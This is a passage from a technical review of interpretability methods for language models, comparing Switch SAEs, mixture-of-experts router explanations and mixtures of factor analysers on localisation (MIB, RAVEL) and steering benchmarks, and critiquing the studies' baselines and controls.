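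Xu and colleagues tested specialisation more directly, with 1,500 past-tense verbs. They sorted the experts from most to least active and plotted the running total of activations. With one active expert per token, the total rose at a nearly even rate, so the verbs were spread across many experts. With several active experts, it rose steeply, so a few experts handled most of the verbs. With 16, the rise was somewhat less steep again.

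The steep curve supports Xu and colleagues' claim that activating several experts encourages specialisation. But an expert that is active on nearly all text would also make the curve steep, even if it had nothing to do with the past tense. Plotting the same curve for random tokens would control for this. The concern is realistic because four of the eight strongest features for the word "apples" came from a single expert, and they covered plural nouns, countable nouns, plants and fruits. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this expert mixes different kinds of category and that specialisation remains imperfect.

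### Evidence from routers inside language models

Researchers have studied routers for longer in mixture-of-experts language models, whose experts perform part of the model's computation. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) compares two accounts of what those experts do. In the first, each expert specialises in one coherent domain, such as medicine. In the second, called *superposed specialisation*, each expert handles several narrow and mostly unrelated topics.

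To compare them, they found the 20 SAE features that best predict when the model uses a given expert. They sorted descriptions of the features into about 50 groups by meaning and counted how many groups each expert's 20 features fell into. A single coherent domain should give one group, and random features would give about 16.6 if the groups were equal in size. The averages were 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE-1B-7B, so the experts are somewhat coherent but far from having one domain each. One expert responded both to preprocessor directives in C and C++ and to herbs and spices. (Groups of unequal size would lower the random figure, so the experts may be even closer to random than these numbers suggest. Shuffling the features among experts would give a better baseline.)

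Lasy and colleagues offer two reasons for the mixture of topics within an expert. First, topics that rarely occur together can share an expert's neurons without interfering with each other. Second, a batch with few documents contains few topics, so a load-balancing loss that penalizes unequal use of the experts within each batch spreads every topic across many experts.

Neither reason fully applies to a Switch SAE. Its features have their own dictionary slots and don't compete for shared neurons in the same way. Since only one expert runs, features that occur together must also be in the same expert, which should make experts more coherent. The balancing argument is weaker if each batch mixes activations from many documents, as is common in SAE training, although unequal topic sizes are still a problem. A Switch SAE's experts could therefore be more coherent than a language model's, but finding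 out would require running the grouping test.

The method for explaining routers carries over better. A Switch router chooses expert i over expert j when (wᵢ − wⱼ)·(x − b_router) is positive. If a global SAE describes x as an offset plus a sum of features z_f d_f, each feature contributes

z_f × d_f·(wᵢ − wⱼ)

to this margin. Suppose a medical feature contributes 1.8, a plural-noun feature contributes −0.8, and everything else adds up to −0.4. The margin is 0.6 in favour of expert i, and removing the medical feature would reverse the choice. Lasy and colleagues use a similar calculation to rank features, comparing the tokens that go to an expert with those that don't. It does mean explaining a local model in the vocabulary of a global dictionary, so an atlas may not free researchers from needing one.

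They then have a language model write an explanation for each expert from its top 45 features. For each feature, the language model is given text where the feature fires and the expert is used, and text where the feature fires but the expert isn't used. A second language model uses the explanation to predict routing on new text. Its predictions are scored by F1, which combines the share of predicted cases that are right with the share of true cases found. F1 averaged 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE-1B-7B, compared with 0.30 and 0.34 for lists of each expert's most frequent tokens. Always predicting "yes" would score 0.26. The explanations help predict routing but leave much of it unexplained.

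A short label would probably predict routing less well. When Lasy and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict routing at layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, it scored 0.19 with only one active SAE feature per token and 0.73 with all 128. Most experts also don't specialize much by source of text. Across 16 parts of The Pile, including scientific papers and code, most experts received tokens from each part roughly in proportion to its share of all tokens.

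Routing can still depend on meaning even if no expert has a single meaning. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, used about 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, sometimes in the same sense and sometimes in different senses. They counted how many experts each pair had in common and corrected for chance:

score = (observed − expected) / (maximum − expected)

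DeepSeek-R1 chooses eight of 256 experts, so two random choices share 0.25 experts on average. A pair that shares four experts scores (4 − 0.25)/(8 − 0.25), or 0.48, after correction for this chance overlap. In DeepSeek-R1 and two Mixtral models, pairs with the same sense shared significantly more experts than pairs with different senses, and the difference was largest in the middle layers.

The difference also grew with model size, but Olson and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 has far more experts than Mixtral, which could be the cause. Two sentences that use "bank" in the same sense are also more likely to share a topic, so the router could be responding to the topic rather than the word's sense.

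Their second experiment is weaker. They trained an SAE on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in a simulated laboratory and found a feature that fires on words such as "Wait", "probably" and "attempt". The model sent these tokens to a small set of recurring experts, which Olson and colleagues interpret as specialisation in patterns of thought. But several of these experts also often process "reactor" and "microscope", which are common words in that task. Without the experts' overall usage rates, one can't tell whether they specialise in doubt or just process many tokens of all kinds.

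### An SAE also chooses

A defender of local models can object that an ordinary SAE also makes a routing decision. A TopK SAE that picks 32 of 24,576 features chooses among about 10¹⁰⁵ possible sets, far more than the number of regions in any MFA. If an analyst must explain why an activation went to region 412, it seems fair to also ask why an SAE chose these 32 features.

Global dictionaries have this problem too. In feature absorption, for instance, a feature stays off on a token that its label fits. A TopK SAE can also turn a feature off just because other features scored higher.

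But an analyst can explain the SAE's choice of 32 features one feature at a time. Labeling each of the 24,576 features once is therefore enough to explain any of the 10¹⁰⁵ possible sets, at least approximately. A region's label has to explain the whole assignment.

A small change in the input can affect a local model's description of an activation much more than its accuracy. If the activation crosses from one region to another, its label, centroid and local coordinates all change, even when the two reconstructions are almost identical. In a TopK SAE with k = 32, by contrast, the description barely changes if the 32nd and 33rd features swap places, because the other 31 stay active.

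### Checking whether an assignment is stable

The first thing to measure is how often two regions fit an activation almost equally well. Responsibilities are a poor guide to this, because in thousands of dimensions even a slight difference in fit pushes them close to 0 or 1. A better measure is how often the second-best region's reconstruction error is within, say, 1% or 5% of the best region's. For a Switch SAE, one can look at the gap between the two highest router scores, then run the second expert as well and count how often it reconstructs the activation better.

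Region numbers are arbitrary, so region 412 in a run with one random seed may correspond to region 77 in a run with another. To measure agreement between two runs, one can take pairs of activations that share a region in the first run and count how many also share a region in the second. With 1,000 equal regions, 0.1% of pairs would do so by chance. Shafran and colleagues compared ways of initialising an MFA but didn't report whether the same activations ended up together.

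Researchers can test agreement across K, the number of regions, on the MFAs that Shafran and colleagues have already trained. For each region in the 32,000-region model, they would find the largest share of its activations that falls into a single region of the 1,000-region model. If that share is near 100%, the larger model has subdivided the coarse region, so the coarse label is still true and the fine one adds detail. If the activations scatter over many coarse regions, the boundaries depend on K, and researchers should be wary of treating either set of regions as the network's own categories.

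Labels can be tested the way Lasy and colleagues tested their explanations. A language model would get a region's label and contexts from both that region and its nearest neighbours, and would have to pick out the region's members. Using neighbours instead of random text makes the test hard enough to be useful, since the model could tell text about emotions from text about tax law with almost any label.

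Changes of wording can then show what the assignment follows. If the labels "narrow" and "broad" are accurate, they make different predictions:

| Change to the text | Narrow region, based on a word | Broad region, based on a theme |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the sentence but keep the word and its sense | same region | same region |
| Keep the word but change its sense | same region | different region |
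| Replace the word with a synonym | different region | same region |

Olson and colleagues' sentence pairs would suit the second row, and their correction for chance works for regions as well as for experts. A move to a neighbouring region with the same theme should count as a smaller failure than a move to an unrelated one. Running the same rewordings through an SAE and measuring how many of its active features stay active would show whether its description is more stable than an atlas's.

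## Testing local models by locating and steering concepts

A region can keep the same members through every rewording even if the network doesn't use it in its computation. To find out whether the network uses a region, researchers have to change activations and observe the output. *Localisation* tests change only the part of an activation that should hold a given concept, then check whether the output changes accordingly. *Steering* tests push the activation towards a concept and check whether the model writes about it. Researchers have run both kinds of test on MFAs.

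### Two localisation tasks

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) presents the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which includes several localisation tasks. In each, the experimenter runs the model on two prompts, a base and a counterfactual, then copies selected features of an activation from the counterfactual run into the base run and lets the base run continue. If those features hold the variable being located, the model should answer as if only that variable had changed. The score is usually the percentage of prompt pairs for which the model gives the expected answer.

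Shafran and colleagues tested MFAs on two of these tasks.

In the multiple-choice task, a base prompt might state that a box is brown and offer A gray, B black, C white and D brown. The hypothesis is that the model first finds the position of the right answer (fourth), called the *pointer*, and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose a counterfactual prompt labels its options P, Q, R and S, and its right answer is second. Replacing only the base prompt's pointer with the counterfactual's should make the model answer B. The model would output Q if the swap carried over the answer itself, and D if the swap had no effect.

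The other task, RAVEL, concerns the continent, country and language of a city. If the base prompt is "Paris is on the continent of" and the experimenter copies in the continent from a prompt about Tokyo, the model should output "Asia". Half of the base prompts ask about a different attribute, and the answer to those should stay the same, so the model should still output "French" for the language of Paris.

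A method can score well above zero on both tasks without locating the concept. The multiple-choice counterfactuals change the answer's position, the letters or both. An intervention that does nothing gives the right answer when only the letters differ, and one that copies the answer letter gives the right answer when only the position differs, so each scores about 33%. On RAVEL, doing nothing scores at least 50%, and more if some pairs of cities share the attribute. In Llama's last layers, where swapping SAE features seems to have almost no effect, scores settle at about 62% for continent, 56% for language and 51% for country, which are reasonable estimates of the score for doing nothing.

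### Selecting components with a mask

*Desiderata-based masking* (DBM) learns which of an activation's features to copy. It gives each feature a switch and trains the switches on labelled prompt pairs to get as many expected answers as possible. At the end of training, every switch is either on or off. The candidate features can be PCA axes, SAE features or the activation's raw coordinates, and "DBM" by itself usually means raw coordinates. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) uses the labelled pairs to learn the directions themselves.

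For the MFA, Shafran and colleagues used a routed version of the mask. The MFA first picks the most likely region, and the mask then covers that region's identity and local coordinates. All five methods therefore use labels, but for PCA, SAEs and MFAs, the labels only select among components that were fitted without them.

| Model and task | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
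| Gemma-2-2B, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
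| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

On RAVEL, the MFA beats PCA and the SAE on every attribute, and the gaps look larger after subtracting the score for doing nothing. For continents on Gemma, the MFA is about 24 points above that baseline and the SAE about 10.

The MFA is much less impressive on multiple choice. It scores below PCA on Llama, below DBM on both models, and more than ten points below DAS. Mueller and colleagues also tried copying the whole activation, which requires no decomposition, and this scored 77 on Gemma and 68 on Llama. The MFA scores two or three points higher than that, and the SAE scores lower.

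Shafran and colleagues say they took the baseline scores from the original benchmark, but some differ from the published scores by up to about three points. The published scores are 81 for PCA on Gemma's multiple-choice task and 83 for DAS on Llama's continents. The MFA's narrow leads in these two comparisons disappear when the published scores are used.

The comparison with SAEs also favours the small MFAs because they were trained on the benchmark's own training prompts, whereas the SAEs came from public collections trained on general text. The table gives the best of four combinations of MFA size and rank, at the best layer. The multiple-choice task has only about 100 training examples, so with 100 or 250 regions, each region can have been fitted to very few activations. These results don't show how well the large general-purpose MFAs would do. Running the same test on the 8,000-region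 models would make the comparison with the SAEs fairer.

On RAVEL, the MFA's continent score for Llama is 82 at layer 17 and still 82 at layer 31, the last. The scores for SAE features and raw coordinates peak at 71 and 78 and then fall to 63 and 65. Scores should fall late in the network, because the model has almost no layers left in which to use an edited city. The MFA's steady score therefore needs an explanation, but Shafran and colleagues don't discuss it. Copying the selected components from an unrelated prompt would be a useful check, because it should bring the score down to the floor.

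### When locality matters

Two controls help show which part of the MFA is responsible for its results. In one, Shafran and colleagues replaced the mixture with a single factor analyser of the same rank, so one region covers all the activations. In the other, which they ran only on Gemma, they kept the regions but let the mask choose only centroids.

| Model | RAVEL on Gemma: continent, language, country | Multiple choice, Gemma | Multiple choice, Llama |
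|---|---|---|---|
| Full MFA | 85.7, 64.0, 60.0 | 80.2 | 70.5 |
| Centroids only | 86, 64, 59 | 39 | not reported |
| One global factor analyser | same as the MFA | 35.0 | 34.8 |

RAVEL doesn't require a mixture, since either centroids without local axes or axes without separate regions are enough. The MFA's lead over PCA on this task must therefore come from something other than locality. One candidate is the noise model, which lets a factor analyser ignore a coordinate that varies a lot independently of the others. It may also help that the mask selects from only 10 or 20 factors.

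On multiple choice, both simplified models score close to 33%, the result expected from a useless intervention. Shafran and colleagues interpret the single factor analyser's failure as support for locality in more complex settings.

I don't think the result supports so strong a claim. PCA, DBM and DAS all use one set of directions for every activation, and on Gemma they score 77.9, 82.1 and 92.0. A global linear subspace therefore encodes the pointer, and DAS finds it much more reliably than the MFA does. The control supports the narrower claim that 25 or 50 global factors are too few. Even the smallest multiple-choice MFA, with 100 regions of rank 25, stores 2,600 vectors. A Gemma activation has 2,304 coordinates, so a global model of the same size could span the whole space.

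DAS isn't the best method on these tasks, either. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports a competition on the same benchmark, in which methods that used non-linear functions during training brought substantial improvements. This suggests that linear directions don't fully capture the concepts. But a non-linear method can transform the space smoothly without dividing it into regions, so the result is only weak evidence for an atlas.

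### Moving towards a centroid

To steer with an SAE, one usually adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activation, x + αd. A centroid is a place rather than a direction, so Shafran and colleagues move the activation part of the way there:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμ

Suppose x is (6, 2) and the centroid μ is (2, 8). With α = 0.5 the formula gives (4, 5), halfway between them, and with α = 1 it gives the centroid. Adding αμ to x instead gives (7, 6) and then (8, 10), which misses the centroid.

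The formula is equivalent to adding α(μ − x), so the steering direction depends on the initial activation x. Steering this way also removes a fraction α of the other information in the activation, such as the topic of the sentence so far.

A trial on layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B supports this choice for MFAs. Interpolating towards centroids scored 0.24 on average, while adding them scored 0.12. For SAE features, adding scored 0.195 and interpolating scored 0.177, but scores vary by about 0.2 between features, so this difference doesn't mean much.

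In the main experiment, the model continued the words "I think that" while the researchers steered it with one of 250 randomly chosen centroids or SAE features per layer. They tried each one at a range of strengths and sampled eight continuations at each strength. GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well they matched the description of the region or feature. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the best strength.

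MFAs roughly doubled the median score of SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and improved it by about a third on Llama-3.1-8B. They also beat difference-in-means, which steers along the difference between average activations with and without a concept. Larger MFAs were not consistently better than small ones. Layer 8 of Llama showed no gain, which lowered that model's average. The MFA's reconstruction error at that layer was far below the SAE's, so low reconstruction error does not reliably predict good steering.

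Two methods that use explicit information about the concept did better still. One names the concept in the prompt. The other, ReFT-r1, learns a steering direction from labelled examples.

MFAs outscore SAEs because their outputs match the concept better, but those outputs are less fluent. On Gemma, MFAs scored between 0.84 and 0.90 for fluency, while SAEs scored between 0.97 and 1.00. The difference in fluency was smaller on Llama.

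Choosing SAE features at random probably underestimates how well SAEs can steer. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes features that mainly respond to the input from those that affect the output, and proposes a way to find features that steer well. In the trial on layer 18, the MFA's average was only about a quarter higher than the SAE's, even though in the main experiment its median on Gemma was about twice the SAE's. This would make sense if many SAE features do almost nothing and a minority work well. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) also reports that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. Someone steering towards a particular concept will pick the best feature available, so the average feature matters less to them than it does in this benchmark.

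Every MFA intervention in the benchmark used a centroid, so the benchmark didn't test the loadings. The evidence for loadings consists of examples. In one example, a region of Llama promotes the names of US cities, and adding its loadings promotes East Coast cities, downtown areas or suburbs. Shafran and colleagues note that a loading often promotes its sub-concept even when the activation lies outside the region. This makes loadings more useful for steering, but it also makes some of them behave like ordinary global directions.

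### An independent test on whole concepts

Appapogu and colleagues published MAxBench in September 2026. It tests whether a representation covers a whole concept and nothing else, using six concepts: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days of the week and years. For each method, the researchers draw random points from its representation of the concept and move the model's activation part of the way towards each point while the model answers an everyday instruction. Five test instructions with 30 points each give 150 answers.

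A language model rates the answers for concept, fluency and how well they follow the instruction. A fourth score, diversity, is high if the answers mention many different animals spread evenly over mammals, birds, fish and so on. Each score runs from 0 to 2, and the final score is their harmonic mean, so one low score reduces it a lot. For example, scores of 2, 2, 2 and 0.4 give a final score of 1.0.

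| Final score, all concepts | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen-3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA, one region | 1.40 | 1.30 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| SAE, top features | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Factor analyser fitted to the concept | 1.58 | 1.25 | 1.23 | 1.45 |
| Random points around the concept's mean | 1.39 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1.02 |
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.61 | 1.71 | 1.75 |

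The MFA outperforms the SAE on two models and does worse on the other two, so the steering advantage that Shafran and colleagues found doesn't hold consistently. On Qwen, the MFA even does slightly better than the factor analyser that used labelled examples of the concept. Prompting works far better than any of these methods on every model except the smallest.

The sampling method puts SAEs and ReFT-r1 at a disadvantage. It draws the strength along each direction from a normal distribution centred on zero, so half of the strengths are negative. An SAE feature has only positive strengths in normal use, and a negative one may push the model away from the concept. This could explain why ReFT-r1, which led the other steering benchmark, scores below the SAE on all four models. Sampling only positive strengths would be an easy correction.

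The MFA's score also depends on which region represents the concept. Appapogu and colleagues choose the one whose average responsibility rises most between unrelated activations and activations for the concept. Days of the week show how this can go wrong:

| Final score, days of the week | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen-3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA, one region | 1.34 | 1.55 | 0.32 | 1.51 |
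| SAE, top features | 0.61 | 0.54 | 1.40 | 1.31 |
| Factor analyser fitted to the concept | 1.80 | 1.72 | 1.80 | 1.84 |

The MFA performs best on three models but very poorly on Llama. A single factor analyser scores 1.80 on Llama, so one Gaussian can represent the days of the week well in that model. The MFA's poor result is probably due to the chosen region, and trying the five highest-ranking regions instead of one would test this.

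Because days form a circle, the researchers also tried a curve through the average activation for each day. It scored 1.93 on Gemma-3-27B, the best result for any method, but 1.71 on Llama, below the flat factor analyser. On Qwen the two scored about the same. Following a concept's true shape seems to help steering less than one might expect.

MFAs had one clear strength, which was producing examples of a concept that were absent from the benchmark's example set. On Gemma-3-1B, the MFA produced 65 mentions of countries outside that set, compared with 26 for the factor analyser and 24 for the SAE. For animals on Llama, the MFA produced 64, the factor analyser 25 and the SAE 34. A region learned from general text can contain more of a concept than the examples used to find it. This again depends on the region, since the MFA produced only three such mentions for vehicles on Llama.

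### How much the offset explains

In the benchmark by Shafran and colleagues, the intervention uses only the centroid, so this offset accounts for all of the gain over SAEs. MAxBench varies the offset and the axes separately, so its results are more detailed.

When Appapogu and colleagues replaced the concept's mean with the origin in their concept-fitted methods, scores dropped on all four models. On Gemma-3-1B, the mean is nearly sufficient. Random points around it, with no learned axes, scored 1.39, level with the MFA and well above the SAE. The fitted factor analyser's axes added another 0.19.

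On the other three models, the random points scored between 0.31 and 0.63. The experiment can't show whether this is because the mean is insufficient, which would support Appapogu and colleagues' suggestion that the axes matter more in those models, or because noise broke the models. The random points differ from the mean by noise in every direction of activation space, and that noise can itself do damage. Fluency fell to 0.64 on Llama and 0.27 on Qwen, compared with 1.72 and 1.56 for the factor analyser.

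Steering straight to the mean, with no noise, might lower the diversity score, but the concept and fluency scores would show what the offset achieves alone. The matching control for SAEs would keep their directions but start from the concept's mean instead of the origin, which the SAE scores in the table use. If that closed most of the gap on Gemma-3-1B and Qwen, it would suggest giving steering methods a good starting point, which doesn't require a mixture of local models.

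### Routed SAEs remain untested

Mudide and colleagues ran no localisation or steering tests on Switch SAEs, and such tests are hard to find for other routed designs. Shi and colleagues give some steering examples for RouteSAE. In one, raising a feature for "do everything possible" made the model answer with phrases such as "I can do this". But RouteSAE routes only between layers, so these examples provide no evidence about dividing one layer among experts.

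Steering a Switch SAE would be simple, because one can add any feature's direction to any activation. Localisation would be harder when the base and counterfactual activations go to different experts, because they then have no active features in common and the variable may have a separate copy in each expert. The mask would have to select both copies so that the intervention removes one and inserts the other. Splitting the score by whether the two activations share an expert would show how much this problem lowers it, and splitting by region would do the same for an MFA. A TopK SAE of equal width, trained on the same text, would be the natural baseline.
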